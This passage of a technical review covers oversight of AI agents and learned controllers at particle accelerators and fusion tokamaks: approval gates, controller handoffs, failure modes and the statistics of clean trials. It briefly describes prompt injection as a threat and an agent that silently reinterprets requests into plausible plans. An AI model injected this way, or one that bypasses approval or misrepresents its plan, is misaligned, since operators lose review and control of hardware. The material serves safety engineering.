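BAIT MCP, one of the APS's own tools, is an example of how an approval step can go missing. It is a tool server, a program that gives an agent functions for operating an instrument. Dozens of APS beamlines, the stations where researchers use the X-rays, use the same standard format to describe their equipment, so the server can work with all of them. The agent reaches the server through a harness, the software that runs the language model and passes its requests to tools.

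The server lets an agent read a detector during a scan but blocks it from moving a motor until the scan has finished. At other times, two of the server's functions change a setting or start a procedure as soon as the agent calls them. Du and colleagues state that the server has no approval step of its own, so the agent moves hardware without review unless the harness requires a person's approval first.

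They left this step out deliberately, because the operator works at the harness and separate approval rules in every tool server could become inconsistent and hard to see. That is a good reason to display all requests in one place, but the harness could still attach a record of the operator's consent to each command, and the server could refuse any command without one. A forgotten approval step would then stop the work instead of letting it continue unreviewed. Du and colleagues recommend something similar for future facility-wide systems, in which the services that carry out commands would enforce the approval conditions.

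### Starting with read-only access

A proposal at CERN avoids the problem at first by giving the agent no control over equipment. ALICE is one of the experiments at the LHC, and its Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) detects collisions and tells the other detectors when to record data. If the main part of FIT fails, ALICE can't collect physics data. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) propose an agent that would help operators diagnose faults in FIT.

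In the pilot, the agent would read measurements, alarms and documents on an isolated network without internet access. Experts would choose which documents it could search and would mark outdated ones. Each answer would show the version and date of its sources. The designers also plan to filter the text the agent retrieves to guard against prompt injection, an attack in which a sentence hidden in a document can act as an instruction to the model.

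Later, the agent could suggest "Quick Commands", such as resetting a group of circuit boards. Experts would approve each procedure and its permitted values in advance. The operator would see the exact low-level operations and confirm them. Ordinary software would block the command if the detector or beam was in the wrong state.

An agent with read-only access can still do harm by giving bad advice. At J-PARC, people restarted the beam because they believed a plausible but wrong explanation, and an agent could just as easily supply one. Mermer and colleagues, whose proposal has no results yet, plan to have operators mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and to measure how long diagnosis takes with and without the agent. But operators may not recognise a wrong diagnosis on the spot, so experts should also check a sample after the cause is known.

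### What agents have got wrong

The fullest account of errors comes from one beamline at NSLS-II, an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of Claude Code agents used for more than 50 hours over three experiments. One scientist directed a lead agent, which coordinated others that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where on the sample to measure next. The researchers then used language models to trace errors through the complete message record.

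The lead agent introduced between 45% and 61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and caught nearly as many. In 8% to 18% of corrections, the scientist caught an agent's mistake. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. These figures cover only errors that somebody eventually corrected, so they exclude any that everyone missed.

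In one case, the scientist wanted measurement points as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent checked and confirmed the setting, but the code did not apply it correctly, and the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The command was correct, so approving it beforehand would not have caught the error; someone had to compare its intended effect with what the instrument did.

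An agent may not be able to make that comparison itself. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes agents that prepared a microscope's tip but could fail when the microscope was in a state that its software didn't show. A human operator can look at the microscope or adjust it by hand.

Approval can also fail because the plan doesn't match the user's request. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) presents an agent that sets up computer simulations of particle collisions and asks the user to approve them. In tests, the agent dropped or reinterpreted parts of some faulty requests, which then reached the approval stage as plans that could look reasonable. Showing the original request beside the plan, with any assumptions marked, would make such changes easier to spot.

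### Approving each action

Requiring an operator's approval is most justified when a mistake would have serious consequences and the agent can wait. At the ALS, any interruption of the beam means at least 30 minutes of lost time and affects experiments at more than 40 beamlines. An operator who spends two minutes reading a script before it moves the insertion devices loses very little in comparison. The workshop's participants agreed on a "co-pilot" model, in which agents recommend actions and people approve the consequential ones.

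Requiring operators to approve every action can cause approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of harmless requests start to accept them without reading them. How serious this becomes depends partly on what counts as one action. The ALS script moved each insertion device to 60 points and spent about six seconds at each, so an hour was enough for about ten devices. Nobody could usefully approve a new move every six seconds for an hour. One approval for the whole script is manageable, provided that automatic limits still apply to each move.

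Developers in other fields have also reduced the number of approval requests. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, an agent can read data and edit files in the user's project without asking, but must always ask before submitting a computing job. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a trapped-ion experiment in which the operator approves only the few safety-critical actions that can't be undone, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. In the automated laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), one approval covers a whole series of measurements with fixed samples and a fixed budget. A stop button halts the agent, but not an injection that the instrument has already started.

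Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes a day, ten of which could interrupt the beam, and one proposal in 200 is wrong. An operator who approves all 100 out of habit might catch 30% of the errors. About once a month, an error that could interrupt the beam would then get through. If the operator reviewed only the ten risky changes and caught 90% of the errors among them, such an error would get through about once every 200 days. But if the software wrongly classed one of those ten as routine, so that the operator never saw it, one would get through about every 105 days.

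The rule that separates risky changes from routine ones therefore needs as much review as the limits do. It should depend on which channel would change, by how much and in what machine state, and the agent should have no influence over it. The trapped-ion system similarly assesses each program by what it would do to the hardware, regardless of how the agent wrote it. Luthra and colleagues also favour accepting low-risk decisions automatically, while people continue to approve safety-critical actions and matters of judgement.

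At the ALS, it seems better for operators to spend their attention approving whole procedures than every write, with the agent submitting a new request before any departure from the plan. Nobody has yet tested this in a control room. Hellert and colleagues do not report how often operators reject or change Osprey's proposals, and a low rejection rate could mean either good proposals or inattentive operators. A facility could test whether operators are paying attention by occasionally inserting a deliberately faulty proposal, with execution disabled, and recording whether the operator catches it.

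## Passing control between people, conventional systems and learned controllers

A handoff transfers command of an actuator from one controller or person to another. Approving an action doesn't determine who commands the equipment before and after it, so engineers planning a handoff have to decide who holds command at each moment, what triggers the change, what information the new holder receives, and what happens if the new holder can't control the equipment.

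In the 2022 trial on TCV by Degrave and colleagues, control of the coils passed from the conventional controller to the learned policy at a preset time (0.0872 seconds). The policy received measurements and a table of targets, but nothing from the conventional controller's internal calculations. The team recommended an interlock or a simpler fallback controller for situations the policy can't handle.

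### Taking over without a jolt

A controller can disturb a steady machine just by taking over. Suppose a PID controller takes over a coil running at 40 volts while the plasma is stationary, 2 millimetres from its target. If the proportional gain is 5 volts per millimetre, the proportional term gives 10 volts. The integral term would normally supply the other 30, but it starts at zero. The coil voltage therefore drops from 40 volts to 10 in one step, which jolts the plasma.

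Control engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which makes the new controller's first command match the old one's last. Here they would preload the integral term with the missing 30 volts.

A policy like the one on TCV has no integral term to preload. Engineers can blend the two controllers' commands instead:

$$u=(1-w)\,u_{\text{old}}+w\,u_{\text{new}}$$

The weight $w$ on the new command rises from 0 to 1 during the handoff. If the old command stays at 40 volts and the new one at 10, a blend over ten equal steps lowers the voltage by 3 volts at a time. Blends need care on an unstable plasma, because the average of two stabilising commands isn't guaranteed to stabilise it.

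*State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "soft transition" of 10 milliseconds, or ten cycles of that tokamak's main control loop. The learned policy took over from PID control at 0.3 seconds and held the plasma until 0.95 seconds. The fast coils that stop vertical instability stayed under PID control throughout, because the policy was too slow for them.

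The plotted plasma current and radial position settled more smoothly after this handoff than over the same period in a comparison shot under PID control. But the team calculated error statistics only for the period from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, to exclude the effects of the takeover. A reader judging the handoff itself would want figures from the excluded period, such as the largest jump in coil voltage and the time the plasma took to settle.

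### Choosing the moment

A fixed handoff time lets designers train the controller for the handoff. On TCV, each simulated shot started from the plasma state at the planned handoff time, as reconstructed from an earlier experiment.

A handover at a fixed time happens whether or not the plasma has formed properly. If formation runs late, the learned controller takes over a plasma different from the one it was trained to start from. It would help to keep the conventional controller in charge until a condition is met, for example that the plasma current is within 10 kA of its expected value. The Advanced Light Source already has rules of this kind, which connect its learned controller only when the beam and equipment are ready.

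At DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues let their policy override the standard shape controller at the end of other teams' shots, when losing the plasma would do those teams little harm. The policy therefore took over plasmas designed for other purposes. It had been trained for a handoff during the steady middle phase of a shot, with the shape already close to its target, and any training simulation ended if the shape strayed more than 16 centimetres. One controller, trained on a plasma with only short bursts of 2-megawatt beam heating, had to control a plasma heated continuously at 7.5 megawatts. Its larger errors lasted until the beams switched off.

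The DIII-D team also handed over control in stages. The machine normally adds together the commands of a shape loop and a faster vertical stabiliser. The policy replaced only the shape loop in shot 201381, and the team switched off the stabiliser partway through shot 201382. Switching it off mid-shot was a good test because the team could compare control before and after the change in the same plasma. If control had worsened after the switch-off, the missing stabiliser would have been the most likely cause.

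*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* describes a network used on TCV in 2026. The network supplied only targets for the coil currents, and conventional controllers still set the voltages.

| Trial | Start of handoff | What the learned controller took over | What stayed with conventional control | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 | 0.0872 s | Voltages of all 19 control coils | None of the control coils | Switch |
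| DIII-D, shot 201381 | Mid-shot | 18 shaping coils | Fast vertical stabiliser | Switch |
| DIII-D, shot 201382 | Mid-shot | 18 shaping coils | Fast vertical stabiliser, until 3 s | Switch, in two stages |
| EXL-50U, 2026 | 0.3 s | Central solenoid and ten other coils | Fast vertical coils | 10 ms soft transition |
| TCV, 2026 | 0.175 s | Targets for shaping-coil currents | Coil voltages, plasma position and current | 25 ms blend |

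### When two controllers claim one actuator

Some handoffs go wrong because nobody has decided which person or system has control. Three of the five controllers and predictors described in detail for PACMAN can change DIII-D's beam power. If two of these ran at once, one might call for more power to raise the pressure while the other called for less to suppress waves. PACMAN would then send neither command and inform the operators.

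*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* calls this approach naive. No operator could resolve the conflict within a 20-millisecond cycle, and the plasma keeps changing in the meantime. The paper suggests that one controller could set a base power and another add a small correction, much as DIII-D already adds its shape and vertical commands. The limits would then have to apply to the total, since two permitted requests can together exceed them. The paper also suggests assigning controllers to different phases of a shot, which seems safer for now because people can check the schedule beforehand.

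Accelerators and their X-ray stations have a slower version of the same problem. An operator, an automatic script and a language-model agent may all be able to move the same motor, and one job can last for hours. The Advanced Photon Source (APS) already has "run-control" variables, which mark accelerator hardware that one process is changing and prevent new automated processes from starting on it. Du and colleagues recommend adding a common lock that every program must hold before changing an instrument. The lock would record its owner and what it covers, expire safely if the owner fails, and let an operator revoke it.

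A lock works only on commands that pass through it. At many APS stations, a program called the Queue Server keeps agents from moving motors during a scan by carrying out one operation at a time. But it can't detect an operator moving the motor from another screen, or a script writing directly to the control system. Du and colleagues therefore want the lock as close to the hardware as possible, in the control layer or firmware that all these routes share.

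If a program crashes after starting a long motor movement, its lock may expire while the motor is still moving. Du and colleagues warn that an unanswered request may still have been accepted, so whoever takes over should check with the software that carries out the commands before sending anything again. They also advise against reporting an operation as cancelled until that software confirms the cancellation. On a tokamak, a lock would need to specify which controller takes over when it expires, because the coils must control the plasma without interruption.

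Agents add a handoff that operators could easily miss. If an agent's language model becomes unreachable, its software may switch to another model halfway through a job. Du and colleagues want that switch to be visible to the user or to require approval. One APS system that searches samples for regions worth measuring keeps a short record of the experiment's purpose, current settings, recent events and completed scans. A replacement model can resume from this record, but it can't take account of a warning that nobody recorded. It may also make different choices from the original model, even with the same record.

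### Switching when the beam looks unfamiliar

People chose when the handoffs on TCV and EXL-50U happened. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have tried to trigger one when conditions differ from those a policy was trained for. Their fallback is extremum seeking, which varies every magnet slightly, each at its own frequency, and uses the resulting changes in beam quality to move gradually towards better settings. It needs no training or model of the machine, and the size of each step is bounded. However, it is slow with many magnets and can get stuck at a mediocre setting.

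*Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a combination of the two, tested in a simulation of the first 12 metres of the laboratory's proton accelerator, which has 22 focusing magnets. A supervisor program switched from the policy to extremum seeking when the average beam size along the line approached 70% of the pipe's 25.4-millimetre radius. The team then shifted one magnet by up to 15 centimetres and made two magnets oscillate independently of the controllers. The policy alone scored about 0.8 out of 1 until the disturbance grew, and then deteriorated. The combination stayed well above 0.6 when the disturbance was worst, and returned control to the policy as the disturbance faded.

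This trigger is easy to understand, but the beam could touch the wall at one point while its average size stayed well within the limit.

The transfer is also smooth only from the policy to extremum seeking. Extremum seeking starts from the policy's recommended settings and moves in small steps, but the policy calculates every setting relative to the magnet's value at the start of the run. If a magnet started at a strength of 3.50 and extremum seeking has gradually moved it to 3.90, a policy correction of +0.15 would make it jump to 3.65 in one step. With a single threshold, a beam near 70% could trigger this jump repeatedly. Using a lower threshold for returning to the policy, such as 60%, and blending the commands would reduce the problem.

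In a later version, Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, used unfamiliarity itself as the trigger. They trained a neural network on 680,000 simulated beam profiles, each giving the beam's horizontal and vertical size, and the slopes of both, at 4,000 points along the line. The network compresses a profile into three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, which cluster around zero for ordinary beams. The supervisor hands command to extremum seeking if

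$$z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that people choose. This sum is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a point lies from a cluster, in the simple case where the cluster has the same spread in every direction.

As the team moved one magnet by up to a metre, the plotted distance rose from roughly 2–4, typical of ordinary beams, to 5–6. The network had no data on the magnet's position, so the change in the beam was enough to reveal the fault. But a metre is a very large displacement, nearly seven times the one in the earlier test, and a real accelerator doesn't measure its beam at 4,000 points.

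Saxena and Scheinker give no false-alarm rate, and their paper does not make clear whether the plotted values are distances or squared distances. If ordinary beams follow the bell-curve distribution that the method assumes, a limit of 5 on the squared distance would flag about 17% of them, while the same limit on the distance itself would flag only about 1 in 65,000.

The detector and the policy also trained on different data. The detector's data came from random changes around one expert-tuned setting, while the policy's covered several beamline configurations and a range of incoming beams. The detector could therefore flag a beam similar to those the policy had trained on, or miss one that was unlike them. A beam or plasma that resembles the training data can also still be unsafe. On EAST, the danger was a rising coil current that the policy did not receive as an input, so a detector that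 monitored only the policy's inputs could have missed it too. Saxena and Scheinker have so far tested only the detection and plan to test the complete switching controller later.

### Taking back an unstable plasma

The hardest time to change controllers is when the old one is already failing. If a plasma on TCV is 1 millimetre out of position and a handback leaves it uncontrolled for 2 milliseconds, the displacement would grow to less than 1.4 millimetres with the slowest instability in the 2022 experiments, and to about 16 millimetres with the fastest. Taller plasmas are more unstable, so one could be lost during a handback that would be harmless for a rounder plasma.

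A working policy can make the transfer easier by preparing the plasma for it. In the main TCV test, the policy finished by returning the plasma to the condition it was in when the policy took over, then lowered the current for a safe shutdown. A failing policy can't be relied on to do this, so the fallback controller has to be able to take over from whatever state the plasma is in. The fallback should run in the background for the whole shot, keep its estimates up to date, and take over while there is still some margin for recovery.

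The EXL-50U trial shows how difficult it could be for a fallback controller to take over from a learned policy. The policy drove the currents in four shaping coils almost to zero and moved much of the work of positioning the plasma from one pair of coils to another. The PID controller adds its corrections to voltages that engineers calculated in advance for a different distribution of currents. If it had taken over mid-shot, those voltages would have pushed the coils back towards the old distribution while the controller was correcting the plasma. Guo and colleagues warn that the policy's distribution may itself reduce the margin against vertical instability in more demanding plasmas. They say that their policy needs a fallback PID controller and interlocks, but they fixed the choice of controller before each shot, so the trial did not test a mid-shot switch to the fallback. Engineers should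 test a fallback from the states that a policy creates as well as from those in which the policy takes over.

Protection systems can also mistake the effects of a handoff for a fault. In TCV shot 87970, a program monitored how much magnetic flux the central coils had left to drive the plasma current. When the flux ran low, the program abandoned the planned shot and sent the network targets for an early ramp-down. The network kept good control of the current and the plasma's height as both fell. But the machine protection system's disruption detector classified the rapid fall in current as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused an actual disruption.

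The detector received no signal that the fall was intentional. A signal that made it ignore planned ramp-downs would fix that, but would also let a faulty controller switch off part of its own protection. It would be better to find a ramp-down slow enough not to trigger the detector, and to include the detector's rule in the simulation. The network had already completed the manoeuvre in simulation, so adding the rule there might have exposed the conflict.

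### Inheriting settings nobody chose

On an accelerator, control often passes to a person, and by then it may have been a long time since anyone adjusted the settings by hand. At CERN's Proton Synchrotron, a learned controller has adjusted the splitting of proton bunches for LHC-type beams since 2023. According to *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026), it has effectively removed the need for manual adjustment, and since 2025 it has kept the quality of the splitting consistent without help. An operator who had to take over would find a good beam produced by phases and voltages that no person had chosen. The operator could tell from the beam that the settings work, but not how close they are to failing or which to change first.

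An operator taking over from automatic control could leave the settings alone, which avoids a jump but means starting from unfamiliar settings. Restoring the last settings that a person chose gives a starting point people understand, but the machine may have drifted a long way since. The rollback at Injector 2 could rely on recent settings, which may not exist after months of automatic control. A compromise is to freeze the current settings, compare them with the old reference, and move one group at a time while watching the beam. Accelerator crews usually have time for this, but a tokamak shot is too short.

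The CERN team trained separate policies for phase and voltage to speed up development. The split might also help when operators take back control, since they could adjust the voltages themselves while the other policy continued to correct the phases. The paper suggests that a simpler, conventional controller may be preferable in the long run, because retraining the policies as conditions change is a burden. Operators could also take over from a conventional controller more easily, because they could work out why it had arrived at its settings.

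Regular manual shifts would help operators keep their skills and could also test these handbacks. A crew could start from the learned controller's latest settings, change to a slightly different beam, and time how long it takes them to restore beam quality by hand.

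## How trials have failed and how much a clean record proves

How often people will have to take back control depends on how often learned controllers fail and what counts as a failure. The mildest failure is poor tracking, in which the machine keeps running but misses its target, as when the X-point on DIII-D was 6.9 centimetres out of place. A trip or disruption is worse because it ends the run, as happened on EAST when a coil was overloaded. Losing machine time because operators have to retune or repair something before continuing is worse still, and damage is the most serious. The same event can be more serious on one machine than on another, since a disruption that ends a single shot on DIII-D might damage the wall of ITER.

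The published accounts of trials on TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3, EXL-50U, Injector 2, KARA, ARES and the Advanced Light Source (ALS) report no equipment damaged by a learned controller. The nearest case was at the ALS, where a data-collection program, not a learned controller, exposed damaged insulation by moving the insertion devices to extreme positions. The accounts mostly report how well the controllers performed, and would probably not record slow harm such as wear or a gradual build-up of radioactivity.

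### Six mismatches

In a July 2026 talk, Santamaria Garcia listed six mismatches between training and the real machine that can make even a well-trained policy fail.

An observation mismatch occurs when a policy's measurements differ from those it had in training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. The team trained a policy to control how fast the plasma rotates at each point from its centre to its edge, which affects its stability. The policy learned on a surrogate model fitted to about 18,000 past DIII-D shots, using profiles that a program had smoothed after each shot. On the tokamak, it received noisier profiles, calculated in real time. In shot 203022 it responded sensibly to new targets, for example by cutting the beams' torque and adding gas to slow the plasma, but the rotation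 stayed offset from the target. Tracking was noticeably better in simulation, where the profiles were smooth. The team had tried fitting the model to real-time profiles instead, but the profiles were too noisy for it to learn well.

In an action mismatch, the machine does something other than what the policy commanded. Suppose a policy adjusts a magnet in steps of 0.5 amperes and keeps its own running total of the setting. The power supply stops at 5 amperes, but the policy has no input that shows this, and its total climbs to 7. When the beam later needs a weaker magnet, the first four reductions only bring the total back to 5, and the magnet doesn't change. Giving the policy the measured current would solve this.

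Uncertainty mismatches include noise larger than in training and conditions outside the training range, such as the sustained heating in shot 201382. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) tried to prepare a policy for such differences by training it on many versions of a DIII-D model. But on the most recent shots, the models explained only 46% of the variation in plasma pressure 0.1 seconds ahead, and their uncertainty estimates were too small. A policy that works on every version of a model can still fail if the real tokamak lies outside the range those versions cover.

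A closed-loop mismatch is a timing error. Suppose a beam is 1 millimetre off centre and the policy commands the right correction, but the next reading comes when the magnet is only halfway to its new setting. The beam is still 0.5 millimetres off, so the policy commands another 0.5 millimetres, and the beam ends up 0.5 millimetres off on the other side. Sonker and colleagues' model had no actuator delays, so their policy was never trained to wait for a correction to take effect.

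A safety mismatch occurs when a protective system intervenes in a way that the controller's training did not include. For example, if an interlock switches off a heating beam for half a second, the pressure falls and the controller may request maximum power. The plasma then receives all of that power at once when the beam comes back.

A hidden transition mismatch occurs when drift, hysteresis or an upgrade makes the machine respond differently from the one in training. Sonker and colleagues' data covered more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded DIII-D several times. Sending an old shot's commands to the machine today would not reproduce the old plasma. Santamaria Garcia suggests including such effects in training, or fine-tuning the policy on the machine.

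The list works better as a checklist before a run than as a diagnosis afterwards. At least three of the mismatches could have contributed to the offset in shot 203022, and the team also had trouble with the gyrotrons and neutral beams during that session. It's impossible to tell from one shot how much each contributed. The rotation near the plasma's centre also jumped after the target changed at 4.5 seconds, then moved back towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without help from the policy. The team looked for an instability that might explain the jump but found no clear evidence of one.

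### The 2022 session at DIII-D

An earlier trial shows how an ordinary software bug can create an action mismatch. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring Reinforcement Learning To Control Nuclear Fusion Reactions*, Ian Char, then a doctoral student, had a three-hour slot on DIII-D on 28 June 2022. Char demonstrated control of the plasma's rotation, though some problems "crept up", and returned at the end of August to continue. The 2023 paper describes the problems in much more detail but doesn't date the shots it covers.

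The policy could set the total power and torque of DIII-D's eight neutral beams, and the team tested the two separately. In shot 191611, it controlled only the power and had to follow a series of rising pressure targets. It reached them all but slightly overshot the last, and the pressure began to oscillate. The plasma then disrupted and the policy lost all control. The team later found a bug in its set-up that made the power change by more than the policy had requested when the beams were already under heavy load, as they were from 4.5 seconds onward.

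A simple calculation shows why that could cause an oscillation. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the pressure and its target, and suppose that each command would close 80% of the gap if the equipment carried it out exactly. If the equipment makes $g$ times the requested change, the next gap is

$$e_{t+1}=(1-0.8\,g)\,e_t$$

With $g=1$, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. With $g=2$, the pressure overshoots, but each overshoot is only 60% as large as the gap before it, so the pressure settles. With $g=3$, each overshoot is 1.4 times as large as the last and the oscillation grows. (Char and colleagues do not report how large the excess was.)

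The team suggests the bug only as a possible cause. When it reran the shot in simulation without the bug, the pressure did not overshoot or oscillate in the runs that reached the higher targets. That fits the explanation, but the policy would be expected to do well in such simulations because it had been trained on them. A better test would have been to add the bug to the simulator and see whether the oscillation appeared.

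In shot 191616 the policy controlled only the torque and had to produce a target difference in rotation between two places in the plasma. It tracked these targets much less well. At 4 seconds it correctly reduced the torque, but the rotation fell quickly and it soon raised the torque again. The university's account of successful rotation control is therefore more favourable than the paper's. The team ran out of time to test DIII-D's existing pressure controllers in the same conditions, but thought those controllers would probably track the pressure more reliably.

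### When sensors fail

Some failures start with the machine, and designers can train a policy to tolerate them. Sorokin and colleagues did this by randomly blanking about 30% of DIII-D's magnetic sensors during training. In a simulated test without the 33 sensors that were actually out of use at DIII-D, their policy's average shape error was 4.1 centimetres, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained specifically for those 33 missing sensors. The policy trained with random blanking is less accurate, but it doesn't have to be retrained whenever another sensor fails.

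With a blanking probability of 10%, the error rose to 5.4 centimetres because the policy had little practice with so many sensors missing. With 50%, the average error was slightly lower, at 3.9 centimetres, but the policy lost the X-point configuration altogether for some target shapes, so comparing average errors alone would have favoured the less reliable policy.

In the policy's shots on DIII-D itself, the same sensors stayed off throughout, because staff had identified them beforehand. The team leaves failures during a shot to future work. These may be harder to handle. Training replaced each missing reading with that sensor's average value, but a real sensor might stick at its last reading or drift, and the fault would have to be detected before software could substitute the average.

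Random blanking also assumes that sensors fail independently. At a 30% dropout rate, it usually removes between about 24 and 44 of the 114 sensors, scattered around the vessel. A failed power supply or data cable could remove many neighbouring sensors at once. In simulation with only 58 sensors working, the error was 8.1 centimetres when the team chose those sensors at random and 5.7 centimetres when it kept the ones that mattered most to the policy. A policy that tolerates 30% random dropout therefore may not cope with losing one important group.

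### What an offline benchmark can test

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) presents RL4F, a benchmark that lets researchers compare training methods without using machine time. It covers control of four plasma profiles (rotation, density, temperature and pressure). The team fitted a group of 25 neural networks to about 18,000 DIII-D shots, then fed the commands from 5,282 real shots into these networks to generate training data. They used twelve methods to train policies on these data and scored each policy by how closely it followed target profiles in 300 other shots, simulated by the same networks.

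This is a fair test of which methods can learn from a fixed set of records and keep correcting a profile over a whole shot. No method was best at every task. RAMBO came first for rotation but last for density and temperature, so a good result on one task is a poor reason to choose a method for another.

RL4F can't show how a policy performs when the model is wrong, because the same model is used to generate the training data and score the results. It covers only the steady part of each shot, and the team removed outlying values, which may include some of the conditions in which controllers fail. Its only score is tracking error, so a policy that followed the target closely while driving a real plasma towards a disruption could still rank first.

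Even the rankings may not hold in another comparison. Sonker and colleagues had earlier compared many of the same methods for rotation control on a similar learned model of DIII-D, using three shots instead of 300. MOBILE came third of 13 in that comparison and last of 12 in RL4F, while MOPO rose from second-last to third. The two comparisons used different training data and test shots, but both simulated the same tokamak and were run by overlapping teams. Bao and colleagues also say that tests on DIII-D have verified policies trained on this kind of model. The published test they cite, shot 203022, had a persistent offset, so "verified" is too strong.

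Designers could make a benchmark like this more useful for safety by adding delayed actuators, clipped commands and failed sensors, and by counting how often each policy crosses a limit, though it would still include only the faults they thought to add.

### How much eleven clean trials prove

Trials on the real machine can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but such trials are usually few. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) based the accuracy figures in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* on 11 shots. They were measuring accuracy, not counting failures, but 11 is a realistic number of trials to use in an example.

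Suppose that every trial has the same probability $p$ of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a controller completes 11 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 23.8%. A controller that failed in almost one shot in four would still have a 5% chance of completing 11 without a failure. The trials alone can't rule out any lower rate, though 24% isn't necessarily the most likely one. For larger numbers of failure-free trials, $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$.

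| Clean trials | Highest failure rate compatible with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 shots takes about 3,000 shots without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails. At one shot every 30 minutes, the shortest interval expected for ITER, 3,000 shots would take about two months of running day and night.

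How much a clean record proves also depends on what counts as a trial. On Injector 2, frozen policies ran for three nights without an interlock trip. If each night is one trial, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% per night. At one step every 10 seconds, the three nights contain up to 12,960 steps, and counting each step as a trial lowers the limit to about 0.02% per step. The second figure is valid only if the steps are independent, but thousands of steps in one night share the same weather, calibration and machine configuration. Nights are the better unit for a fault that depends on any of these.

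Tokamak shots aren't fully independent either. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, point out that an experiment often affects how the machine behaves afterwards. Eleven shots on one day may therefore provide less information than 11 spread over a year.

Changing the policy weakens the record further. If a team collects 3,000 clean trials but retrains the policy after every 100, no version has more than 100 trials, and the limit for each is 3%. The team can pool the trials only if it has reason to think the versions fail in the same way. Changing the machine raises the same problem, even if the policy is frozen. Success in easy trials is also weak evidence of success in hard ones, so 3,000 shots with weak heating would not have revealed the fault in shot 201382.

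Engineers can reasonably reply to this arithmetic that they don't establish safety by counting clean runs alone. The builders of the LHC's beam dump system tested its parts and analysed how they fit together, rather than crashing thousands of full-power beams to show that it works. Nobody can yet analyse a neural network part by part in this way, but engineers can do so for the limits and fallback controllers around it.

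Testing a policy and its fallback separately can reduce the number of trials considerably. Suppose that 59 clean trials show that the policy fails less than once in 20 shots, and 299 clean tests show that the fallback fails less than once in 100 takeovers. If the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one shot in 2,000. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. The result depends heavily on independence, which may not hold, because a state that makes the policy fail may also be one from which the fallback can't recover.

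### Failures that nobody publishes

The calculation also assumes that every trial appears in the record. Suppose that 20 teams each run 11 shots with controllers that fail 10% of the time. About six teams will have no failures, by luck. If only those six publish, the literature will contain 66 shots without a failure, and a reader who pools them will put the failure rate below 4.4%.

A failed session may go unpublished for ordinary reasons. A few shots spoiled by a bug or a broken gyrotron give little material for a paper, and a student may have no machine time left to repeat them. A company may not want to publicise a failure of something it hopes to sell. Some failures have been published, including those in shots 191611 and 203022 and the interlocks on Injector 2, but nobody knows what share of all failures they represent.

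Results can also change or disappear between an announcement and a full paper. A 2025 conference abstract, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, reported preliminary control of both rotation and density on DIII-D. Another abstract from the same project, by Sonker and colleagues, described rotation control in the first shots as successful. The 2026 paper reports a persistent offset in rotation and omits density control without explanation. Density control may have failed, or the team may be saving those results for another paper.

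Santamaria Garcia and colleagues describe most uses of reinforcement learning on accelerators as "isolated, one-off efforts", which makes their results hard to combine. Facilities could help by publishing a count of the shots or beam-hours in which a learned controller was in control, with the grade of any failure. They already have this information in their logs, and the count would include runs that no paper reported.

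### Building evidence in stages

Since no team can begin with 3,000 shots at full power, the practical approach is to give a policy more authority as evidence accumulates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Fusion*, Schneider describes how developers of self-driving cars do this. They replay recorded drives through new software, then test it in simulation, on a closed track, in a few cars and finally in the whole fleet. Schneider, who supervised Char's doctorate, worked on such cars before turning to tokamaks.

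On an accelerator or tokamak, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old recordings | Wrongly scaled inputs and absurd commands | How the machine would respond |
| Simulation | Instability, and limits the policy crosses | Errors in the simulator |
| Shadow running | Noisy, late or missing live signals | The effects of the policy's own commands |
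| Low power or a short window | Actuators that respond wrongly or late | Slow faults and full-power behaviour |
| Longer runs with more actuators | Drift and conflicts with other controllers | Rare faults |

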